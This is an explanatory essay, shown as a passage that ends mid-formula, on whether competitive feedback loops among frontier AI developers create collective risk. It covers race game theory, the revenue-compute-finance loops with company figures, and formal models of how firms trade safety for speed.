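# Competitive feedback loops in AI development, and whether they create collective risk without a bad actor

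## What the feedback loops are and what is in dispute

Competitive feedback loops in AI development occur when each advance in AI supplies some of the money, hardware or labour for the next, and several companies run such loops in competition with one another. The companies building the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. Many of their employees think this competition pushes everyone to move too fast. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, has 1,386 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Without blaming anyone in particular, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, because each company and each country is under intense pressure not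 to slow down alone. People disagree about whether the incentives of parties who would each rather avoid a danger can still create it.

### How the loops join up

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, under little human direction. Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to design, train and test better AI systems. Much of that work is programming, and agents have become good at it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that the AI-written share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits to over 80 percent between January 2025 and May 2026. Research involves more than writing code, and the share of research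 and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision was lower, rising from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026.

In a feedback loop, a system's output feeds its next round of growth. AI development has several loops that share parts. Companies use investors' money to buy compute, which they use to train better models and run them as agents for paying customers. The revenue, and the hope of more, brings in more money for compute. Companies also use the same agents to write code and run experiments, so that the next model comes sooner or needs less compute to train. This research loop can turn much faster than the hardware loop, because a developer can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Competition connects the loops of different companies. When one developer has a stronger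 model, the others could lose customers, staff and investors, so they spend more, and sooner.

The loops will not necessarily keep accelerating. Better computer chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. Chan and colleagues argue that the difference now may be how much of the next generation's development AI systems would do themselves. They also list four things that slow the loops. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, experiments and training need compute and data, some tasks resist automation, and some steps take time, such as training runs, which can last three months or more.

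The argument about competition assumes that being first is worth a lot. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), three researchers then at OpenAI, state this assumption openly in an early paper, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, and concede that it may be false. Latecomers can borrow from the leader's research and learn from its mistakes in the market. But if a small lead compounds through the research loop, the advantage of being first grows, and so does the temptation to save time on testing. This can happen without a finish line, since firms may race perpetually to stay ahead of one another.

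### Two firms and one changed payoff

An externality is a harm that one party's action does to others, and that the party therefore does not count in full. Askell and colleagues give the example of a possible brake fault that led Volkswagen to recall more than 8,000 cars in 2018. The fault endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. An AI catastrophe would be an unusual externality because it would also harm the developer. The developer has reason to count its own share of the loss, but not everyone else's. The threat of lawsuits does not fully solve this problem, since a company cannot pay out more than it has.

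An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. It can still be bad for every party. The numbers below come from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which criticises the picture of a race between rival states that they represent. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the best humans at every kind of thinking.) The numbers apply equally well to two firms, A and B. Higher is better, and the exact sizes are invented.

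| | B slows down | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A speeds up | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B slows down, A's payoff is 3 if it also slows down and 4 if it speeds up. If B speeds up, A's payoff is 0 if it slows down and 2 if it speeds up. A therefore does better by speeding up whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both speed up and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing down. This is the prisoner's dilemma. It involves an externality, because a firm that speeds up when both had been slowing down gains 1 while its rival loses 3.

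If the payoff for speeding up alone falls from 4 to 2 and the rest of the table stays the same, A's best response to a slow rival is to slow down too. Both firms slowing is then an equilibrium, and both speeding up remains one. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. A firm's choice now depends on how much it trusts its rival. If it thinks the rival will slow with probability *q*, it expects 3*q* from slowing and 2 from speeding up, so it slows when *q* is above two thirds. In the original table, speeding up is worth 2 + 2*q*, which is more than 3*q* at every probability, so no amount of trust would help. At one stage of their argument, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the 4 only to 3, and the payoff for both speeding up to 1. Slowing and speeding up are then equally good against a slow rival, so slowing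 is as good as speeding up only for a firm certain that its rival will slow too.

*Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), a work on cooperation among learning software agents, says that players defect out of fear in a stag hunt and out of both fear and greed in a prisoner's dilemma. In either game, sensible players can all end up defecting even though they would all be better off cooperating, but the remedies differ. In a stag hunt, each firm needs assurance that the other is really slowing down, which depends largely on inspection. In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance by imposing a limit or safety requirement on every developer at once, with penalties for violations.

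Those who think the lone racer's payoff is low usually cite the danger of building. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at the organisation AI Impacts, gives a numerical example called the safety-or-suicide race. Building costs 1, a lone builder takes 10 from its rival, and any building brings a 50 percent chance of a disaster in which everyone loses 10 instead. If the rival doesn't build, building is worth −1 on average and not building is worth 0. If the rival builds, building is worth −6 and not building is worth −10. Each player therefore wants to do what the other does. (The danger also lowers the payoff when both build, which the single change to the table above leaves out.) If the chance of disaster were below 45 percent and the other figures stayed the same, the game would be an ordinary arms race again; above 90 percent, neither player would want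 to build, whatever the other did.

A philosophy teacher's 2026 essay, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, turns this into a general threshold. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the size of the loss in a catastrophe, and *p* the chance that whoever builds first causes one, with joint restraint worth zero. A firm gains by breaking away from a rival who has slowed only if (1 − *p*)*W* is greater than *pD*, so the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when *p* rises above *W*/(*W* + *D*). If catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 50 percent; if it is nine times as bad, 10 percent; if ninety-nine times, 1 percent. The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, so a frightening rival cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, although it does raise the trust a firm needs before it will slow.

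The formula depends on how the people in charge see *W*, *D* and *p*, which is harder to pin down. One reader of the essay objected that for an individual leader, building quickly could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age, which makes *W* very large. Specialists have not settled on one game to model the race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) models a race between states for superhuman AI as a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma, while *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the RAND research institute, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Two-by-two tables also leave out that caution comes in degrees, that firms meet repeatedly (which generally makes cooperation easier), and that a firm can neglect safety without ever having decided to.

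### Accident, misuse and structure

The games show how incentives can produce harm. Discussions of AI risk had tended to focus on misuse and accidents, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this missed a great deal. They define misuse as the unethical use of AI, most clearly with malice, as when someone fakes a video to disrupt an election. An accident is harm from a system behaving in an unintended way, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Both categories focus on the last step in the causal chain, which suggests stopping a person or making an engineer more careful. Structural risk comes from the incentives and arrangements around a technology. They suggest that in many situations the level of risk would stay about the same if any one agent behaved differently. Similarly, to understand an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made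 the slope so steep than what set it off.

One historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. The trains worked and nobody misused them, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. According to a prominent but contested interpretation, this helped cause a war that grew largely out of defensive decisions.

A more recent case, the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, is harder to classify because it can be called an accident, but incentives explain why the car's emergency braking system was off. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for that system to prevent the collision, although commentators blamed the car's vision system. Engineers had switched the braking system off because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside competitors'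 vehicles. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering whether to cut the unit.

For that reason *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post written with the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a perspective on all kinds of risk. On this view, one can ask how much incentives contributed to a given danger and how much changing them would reduce it, but it makes little sense to ask what percentage of AI risk is structural.

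Systemic risk is the separate risk that failures spread through the links between parts of a system, so that the whole fails even though each part looked sound. The standard example is a stock-market crash in which automated trading programs trigger one another's trades within moments. Systemic risk does not require a race, since a fault can spread through software that everyone relies on, and two developers can race dangerously without any such link between them.

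### What "no bad actor" can mean

The phrase has three meanings, and arguments about AI races often slide between them.

"Without a bad actor" can mean that nobody intends harm. This condition is easy to meet. The Uber engineers met it, and so would a developer that released a dangerous model out of overconfidence.

In a stricter sense, "without a bad actor" can mean that nobody reasons badly, so that every party weighs the evidence properly and chooses what is best for itself given what it expects of the others. An overconfident developer does not meet this condition, but the firms in the table do, and they still end up with 2 each.

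"Without a bad actor" can also mean that nobody is morally at fault, a question on which game theory offers little help. A later comment on the *Clarifications* post borrows a legal scale that runs from intent through oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of one) and negligence (a chance the party should have known about) to accident. A developer that believes its next model has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and builds it because a rival otherwise would, may mean no harm and reason soundly, but on this scale it looks reckless. Calling the risk "structural" can obscure this. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarked that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas "structural" sounds to him as if no specific person or organisation was in the wrong.

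A reasonable actor is one that wants no harm, weighs the evidence properly and counts catastrophe as a loss to itself. This definition doesn't settle whether such an actor is also blameless.

### Three claims and four views

The worry about competitive loops combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others. One is that the loops shorten improvement cycles, with each model helping to produce the next one sooner. This claim is about technology and money, and it could be true of a single company with no rivals.

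Another claim is that competition pushes reasonable actors to move faster than they would jointly choose. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the obstacle is that each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down. But a pace that firms dislike is not always bad for everyone else. Askell and colleagues observe that companies in a price war would all be better off if it stopped, but their customers mostly benefit from it.

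So the worry also assumes that the extra speed is dangerous, which depends on what people would do with the time they gained by going slower. Chan and colleagues expect that attack and defence could keep pace with each other in computer security, where AI can accelerate both. They are less hopeful about biology, because although AI might help to design both viruses and vaccines, a virus spreads by itself while a vaccine has to reach people one at a time. Defenders of speed reply that research on making AI act as its designers intend needs the most capable models to study and to work with, so a delay would hold back safety work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct this argument before opposing it.

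There are four broad views on these claims. The first is that even careful firms race too fast because each wants the prize for being ahead but bears only part of the shared danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) tries to measure these two pressures separately. The second is that harm can build up across society as it comes to depend on AI and absorbs repeated disruptions, even if no single decision looks disastrous. The third is that particular people are choosing to race and should answer for it. Grace (2026) lends support to this view by arguing in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for those who do it. The fourth is that competition is safe or even protective, because customers, courts and regulators punish careless firms, and strong rivals keep any one developer from gaining unchecked power.

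## How money, chips, electricity and AI agents feed one another

Part of the worry about competitive loops concerns only money and hardware, and companies and researchers publish enough figures to trace each step. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, calls the cycle from revenue to compute to better models the compute feedback loop. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe the loop at two scales. In a whole economy, AI raises output, and part of that output pays for more compute. In a single company, revenue pays for more compute. They regard the company-level loop as clearly operating already.

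The company version assumes that a growing firm can buy more chips without raising their price much. This is fair for one firm, but less so when several rivals grow at once and order from the same few suppliers.

### From better models to revenue and confidence

Analysts often measure AI companies by their run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. You and Bye put the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. A new model can raise revenue very quickly, because customers reach it over the internet and can start paying for it on the day of its release. Anthropic more than tripled its run rate in the first quarter of 2026, soon after its Opus 4.5 model made coding agents much more useful.

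These figures show that revenue can respond quickly, but they overstate how much each better model adds. Revenue also grows as more people adopt existing models, and You and Bye expect it would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving. As a precedent for a slowdown, they point to OpenAI's revenue, which grew more than tenfold after ChatGPT launched, then only threefold in 2024. The combined total also mixes two accounting methods, since Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

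A new model may also fail to bring in more money. OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below what the company had hoped for, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). Insiders blamed the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2 and said that customers had not increased their spending. OpenAI also cut the prices of two recent models after corporate customers moved some tasks to cheaper Chinese ones, as The Next Web reports in *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. Price cuts can win customers back, but each sale then contributes less towards the next data centre.

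Investors can supply money before the revenue exists. In November 2025 Anthropic announced plans to put $50 billion into American computing infrastructure, when its revenue run rate was below $9 billion. A year later it raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX had set the previous record of $75 billion in June.

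### From money to chips, buildings and power

Most of the cost of a data centre comes before it serves its first customer. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The same page puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. That was almost 60% of Anthropic's revenue for the quarter, which was about $17 billion.

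Large cloud companies build much of this capacity and rent it out. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their expected capital spending on AI at nearly $700 billion for the year. In June, Epoch AI estimated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter (*AI data centers*). After that, the five companies as a group would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building at the same pace.

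Each dollar also buys more computing than it used to. Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, but Epoch AI calculates that it delivers roughly 200 times the performance. For this reason, 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* argues that a company that doubles its revenue can more than double its compute. The company can then run more copies of its models and train better ones, so its revenue might more than double in turn. This depends on customers wanting the extra work at a good price and on suppliers being able to deliver the chips.

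The supply of AI chips, measured by the computing power sold each quarter, grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Frontier developers can grow faster than this supply for a time. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other users, so a developer with enough money can take a larger share of what exists. One company's feedback loop can therefore run faster than the whole industry's. Some of the compute it gains would otherwise have gone to other buyers, including rival developers, and this source of growth runs out as the leading companies come to hold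 most of the supply.

The delays here are much longer than in the revenue link. Builders can take the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years, which is fast for construction on this scale but slow compared with a software release. Equipment also arrives in batches. In one Anthropic deal, lenders release their money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks of chips arrive.

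Companies therefore have to build for demand they can only guess at. Suppose construction takes two years. By the time the site opens, a company will need nine times its present capacity if demand triples each year, but only 2.25 times if demand grows by half each year. Sensible planners with these two forecasts could differ by a factor of four on how much to order today. A company that orders too little may lose customers to a rival that ordered more, while one that orders too much still has to pay for the idle machines.

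Electricity also causes delays, because developers cannot install the supply along with the servers. They need a site with a large grid connection, permits and electrical equipment, and few sites have all three. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, and the power capacity of the largest single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

### From compute to better models, and to agents

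A developer can use compute to train a model, to test ideas for the next one, or to serve customers. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, final training runs used only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and experiments used the rest. Extra compute therefore mostly lets developers try more ideas. A training run can take months, but once it ends, the developer can run the new model on existing chips. A better model can thus raise the earnings of data centres that are already years old.

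Agents raise the demand for compute because they do not wait for a person. A chatbot is idle while the user reads its reply, but an agent with a programming task may read files, write code, run tests and fix its own mistakes for hours. At each step, the model has to process a growing record of the work so far. One person can also run several agents at once. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

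Agents can also raise the revenue from each user. Customers will pay more for a finished task than for an answer to a question, and businesses that pay by use, rather than through a flat monthly subscription, pay more as they delegate more work. In a hypothetical case from 80,000 Hours, a chip that costs $2 an hour to run does the work of a human professional, so it could bring in $20 an hour or more. Current agents do not match professionals across the board, and competition would push the price down towards the cost. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's third-quarter recovery partly to a greater focus on agents, alongside new models and price cuts.

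Axios reports that the cost of a given amount of AI work is falling steeply, but use is rising faster, so total spending keeps climbing. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal.

The capacity to run agents can also grow faster than computing power in general. Epoch AI found that over a year it rose 4.6-fold, while raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. Serving an agent depends on chips' memory and how quickly they exchange data, as well as how fast they calculate. Epoch AI also estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones. This estimate of hardware capacity gives little indication of how many agents customers would pay for.

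### A worked example: OpenAI's third quarter

OpenAI's accounts show how much the loop can depend on expectations. The first two rows below come from Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, and the other two are calculated from them.

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
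| Costs (revenue plus loss) | $16.8 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Share of costs not covered by revenue | 60% | 52% |

Outside money, including money raised earlier, therefore funded about half of OpenAI's spending in the third quarter. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, as the Chinese financial news site 金融界 notes in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). With that pay included, the loss was $13.5 billion. An operating loss can also differ from cash spent, because a company can record a cost in one quarter and pay it in another.

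Whether this is alarming depends on how fast revenue grows. Between the two quarters, revenue grew by 49 percent and costs by 24 percent. If both kept growing at those rates, revenue would almost catch up with costs after four more quarters, and the losses along the way would total about $29 billion. If revenue instead stayed at the November run rate, or $12.5 billion a quarter, while costs grew as before, the losses over the same four quarters would total about $99 billion. Neither case is a forecast. Some costs would rise more slowly if sales were flat, since OpenAI would have fewer requests to serve. But the same spending plan could need more than three times as much outside money if revenue stopped growing.

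If investors came to expect the second case, they would probably ask for a larger stake or refuse to invest. OpenAI would then have to cut spending. It could quickly reduce hiring, experiments and the free service it gives to hundreds of millions of people, but it would still owe payments under long-term compute contracts. Its suppliers would expect fewer orders, so their share prices would fall and their borrowing costs would rise. Builders would probably finish many of the data centres already under construction, so the supply of compute would keep growing for a year or two after the funding stopped.

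OpenAI has already met some of this reluctance. Landymore cites a report that it struggled to close a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI misses internal revenue targets at $50bn annualised* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, says that news of the company's flat revenue also set off a fall in technology shares in Asia. Yet Anthropic had completed its record share sale only weeks earlier. Its third-quarter operating loss was $567 million, about a twentieth of OpenAI's adjusted loss, on revenue of almost $17 billion. Investors seem to have become more selective among developers without turning away from AI as a whole. If so, weak results at one company may slow its own loop while leaving more money, chips and customers for its rivals.

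### What slows the loop

More money speeds up the loop only if suppliers can use it to build more machines. An AI chip needs a processor, stacks of very fast memory (high-bandwidth memory), and advanced packaging, a difficult manufacturing step that joins them into one part. A shortage of any of these delays the finished chip. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI also reports that memory now makes up 63 percent of the chips' component cost, up from 52 percent in early 2024. Some of that rise may reflect chips that carry more memory, but scarce parts also tend to get more expensive. Some of the industry's extra spending then goes to higher prices instead of more chips.

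Electricity can hold back a company that already has chips. The testing firm Artificial Analysis now ranks hardware by how many agents it can run per megawatt, because the availability and cost of power increasingly limit capacity. More efficient chips let a company run more agents on the same power connection, but they don't help a site that has no connection. Its developer has to wait, move or cancel the project, so announced capacity is a poor guide to how much compute will exist in two years.

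Spending also has limits. Epoch AI estimates that investment in data centres, computing hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of US economic output in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent. Three more doublings would take it above 11 percent. Spending on that scale would require AI to earn far more than it does now, or other parts of the economy to give up labour, materials and savings.

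Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) nevertheless argues that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. It traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, much of which lenders had agreed to before the company's revenue took off. This is good evidence that investors will lend against future growth. But Anthropic's growth then exceeded almost everyone's expectations, and OpenAI's difficulties came a few months later. Much of the lending to support Anthropic's expansion also depended on help from suppliers.

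### When suppliers guarantee their customers' debts

Companies other than Anthropic borrowed most of this money. One, set up for the purpose, borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys racks of TPUs (Google's own AI chips) and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees $30 billion of the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and it then covers what is still owed on the guaranteed debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. Google has similarly promised to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack, which rents five data centres on Anthropic's behalf, fails to pay. Those data centres have about $15.2 billion of debt in total.

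Each party has a sensible reason to take part. Anthropic gets chips without paying for them in advance, the suppliers sell more chips, and lenders get a guarantee from Broadcom, an older company with more varied income. The guarantee also lowers the cost of borrowing. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75 percent interest and the rest of the debt, which has no guarantee, pays 8.5 percent, though part of that gap exists because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first. Investors still put $4.5 billion into the debt without a guarantee, so they were not relying on Broadcom alone.

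The danger is that the guarantee and the debt both depend on demand for AI. Anthropic would be most likely to miss its payments if that demand collapsed, when used chips would fetch little and Broadcom would be selling fewer new ones just as its guarantee came due. The resale values in this example are invented. If Anthropic defaulted while the whole $34.5 billion was outstanding and the racks sold for 80 percent of that sum, Broadcom would owe $2.4 billion. If a glut of chips cut the price to 40 percent, it would owe $16.2 billion, nearly seven times as much. The real exposure would usually be smaller, because the lenders pay out in stages and Anthropic's payments reduce the debt over time.

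These links make the deals a systemic risk. A default could reduce the value of chips that secure other loans, and lenders with losses on one data centre might refuse to finance the next. Even developers that had kept up their own payments would then find it harder to borrow. Keeping each deal in a separate company makes the losses easier to trace, and the cap on Broadcom's guarantee limits what Broadcom can lose on this deal. Neither protects against a fall in demand that affects all the deals at once.

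Anthropic's prospectus lists $900.9 billion of committed infrastructure spending, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would need more than 13 years to earn that much, so the commitments make sense only if revenue keeps rising steeply. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone describe the chip deal as the first of a series meant to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing through 2028 for developers including Anthropic and OpenAI. At the same cost per gigawatt, the series would require roughly $700 billion of debt. Epoch AI expects a good payment record on the early deals to make later ones larger and cheaper, which would also increase how much lenders and suppliers could lose if demand falls.

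## The view that careful firms still race too fast

Money and compute limit how fast developers can go, but each chooses its own pace within those limits. On this view, even firms that fear a catastrophe choose a pace they all regret, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns of a commercially driven "race to the bottom" and proposes coordinated limits that would let developers keep their commercial advantage.

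The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company can lose market share if it delays a release for more testing, and that many harms from AI are externalities. But a firm that fears for its own survival might still put safety ahead of keeping customers. Researchers have therefore modelled how fast firms would go if they would themselves lose everything in a catastrophe. These models leave out harm to anyone else, so if the firms go too fast, they do so by their own standards.

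### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gave the argument an early mathematical form. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The probability that this AI works is equal to the winner's safety level, and if it doesn't work, it causes a disaster. A team that chooses a safety level of 0.7 gives up 0.7 points in the race and, if it wins, still has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

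A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not care which team succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams, and none knows how capable it or anyone else is. They all choose the same safety level, *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *se*/μ per unit of safety it gives up. But each unit given up also raises the chance of disaster in the races the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of 1/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

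More teams therefore mean less safety, and so does stronger enmity. With μ set at 1, the formula gives these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

The teams would all prefer to be safer. With three teams and an enmity of 1, each chooses a safety level of one third and expects a payoff of 1/9. If all three chose complete safety, each would still win a third of the time, and its expected payoff would triple to 1/3. But if just one team chose complete safety, it would win only about one race in 81.

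The risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about capability. When two teams have an enmity of 1 and μ is 2, so that capability counts for more than risk-taking, both choose complete safety if they know nothing about anyone's capability. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is 33 percent, because a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate. If each also knows the other's, the chance is 42 percent, because the stronger team takes risks whenever the weaker one is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues also found an exception to the rule that adding teams raises the danger. When capability matters enough and each team knows only its own, adding teams lowers the danger, since only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins in a large field.

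All of this depends on how much the teams mind losing. With no enmity between them, they choose complete safety no matter how many teams there are. A company that would be almost as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own would behave much the same way, so the argument holds only if being first brings a large private reward. The model also doesn't include time, so it can show teams taking too few precautions but not how many months of delay they would accept.

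### When winning is worth less than nothing

Fear of a shared danger sometimes restrains people. *Information Hazards in AI Races* mentions one proposed reason why so few have been willing to use biological weapons, which is that they are relatively likely to infect whoever uses them. But a state can avoid that danger by not using its own weapons, while an AI firm that stays out of the race can still suffer a catastrophe that a rival causes, as in Grace's safety-or-suicide race.

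*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) centers its model on this difference. In the model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of doom but delays AGI's arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, and the danger rises.

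Beyond a critical number of firms, reaching AGI first has a negative expected value for the winner, but firms keep racing because each expects to do even worse if a rival wins. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first firm to reach AGI gains 6 if all goes well, and every firm loses 10 in a catastrophe. With two firms, each spends enough on safety to keep the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent, so the winner's expected payoff is 2.8. With six firms, safety spending falls, the chance of catastrophe rises to 50 percent, and the winner's expected payoff drops to −2. Each firm would now prefer that nobody reach AGI. But if a rival gets there first, the firm's expected payoff is −5, because it shares the risk of catastrophe and gets none of the gain, so it keeps racing.

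Dziuda gave the same explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. In the invented example, trust alone would not solve the problem. If all but one of the six firms withdrew, the last would be free to be careful and would probably want to continue. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accordingly find that mergers can help in some circumstances, as can mechanisms that let a firm commit to caution.

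In their model, more money and compute per firm always bring AGI sooner. These extra resources can make the outcome safer when the number of firms is below the critical number, because firms have room to spend on safety as well as speed, but they make it more dangerous when the number is above it. A limit on compute could therefore make the outcome more dangerous in an industry with few firms. Working out whether today's industry is above or below the critical number would require good estimates of the prize and the danger, and people disagree about both.

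Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that the model offers a new way to read companies' calls for regulation. Even a firm that isn't especially public-spirited may want an industry-wide rule, because it would relieve the pressure to give up safety. That would explain how executives can warn of disaster while spending billions on development. Another possible explanation is that a firm in the lead wants everyone to slow down equally, since that would preserve its lead.

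### How much safety must a month of delay buy?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, adds the missing timeline by modeling a takeoff period, which starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm chooses a constant share of its compute for capability research, devotes another 5 percent to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

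Hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has happened yet. Cumulative hazard is the total over the whole takeoff. A steady hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to 0.12, or about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. A slower takeoff leaves more time for safety research, which makes every later stage less dangerous, but it also prolongs exposure to AI that is already dangerous. *V* is the net fall in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. In Gan's main case, *V* is large when firms move fast and shrinks as they slow down, so firms slow down until another month of delay would no longer be worthwhile.

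Suppose a common rule sets the same pace for all *N* firms. A month's delay reduces the value of the prize by *r*, the monthly discount rate, because a payoff next month is worth slightly less than the same payoff today. No firm loses ground to another, and one of them still wins the prize. The firms as a group therefore accept the delay if *V* is at least *r*.

If one firm delays alone, it lowers the industry's total hazard by only *V*/*N*, because its own AI accounts for 1/*N* of that hazard. The externality in the model is that every firm benefits equally from this reduction, but the firm making the sacrifice counts only its own benefit.

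A delay also makes the firm less likely to win. Let Π be the prize and *B* what each firm keeps if there is no catastrophe, whoever wins. The prize's share of the industry's total value is then π = Π/(Π + *NB*). κ measures how much a head start helps. Each month ahead multiplies a firm's odds against a rival by exp(κ), or roughly 1 + κ. When all *N* firms are level, each has a 1/*N* chance of winning, and a month's delay lowers that chance by about κ × (1/*N*) × (1 − 1/*N*). Multiplying that drop by the prize and dividing by the firm's expected payoff, Π/*N* + *B*, gives a fractional loss of κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*.

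The firm accepts the delay only if the benefit covers both costs:

*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*

Multiplying through by *N* gives the threshold for a racing firm:

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

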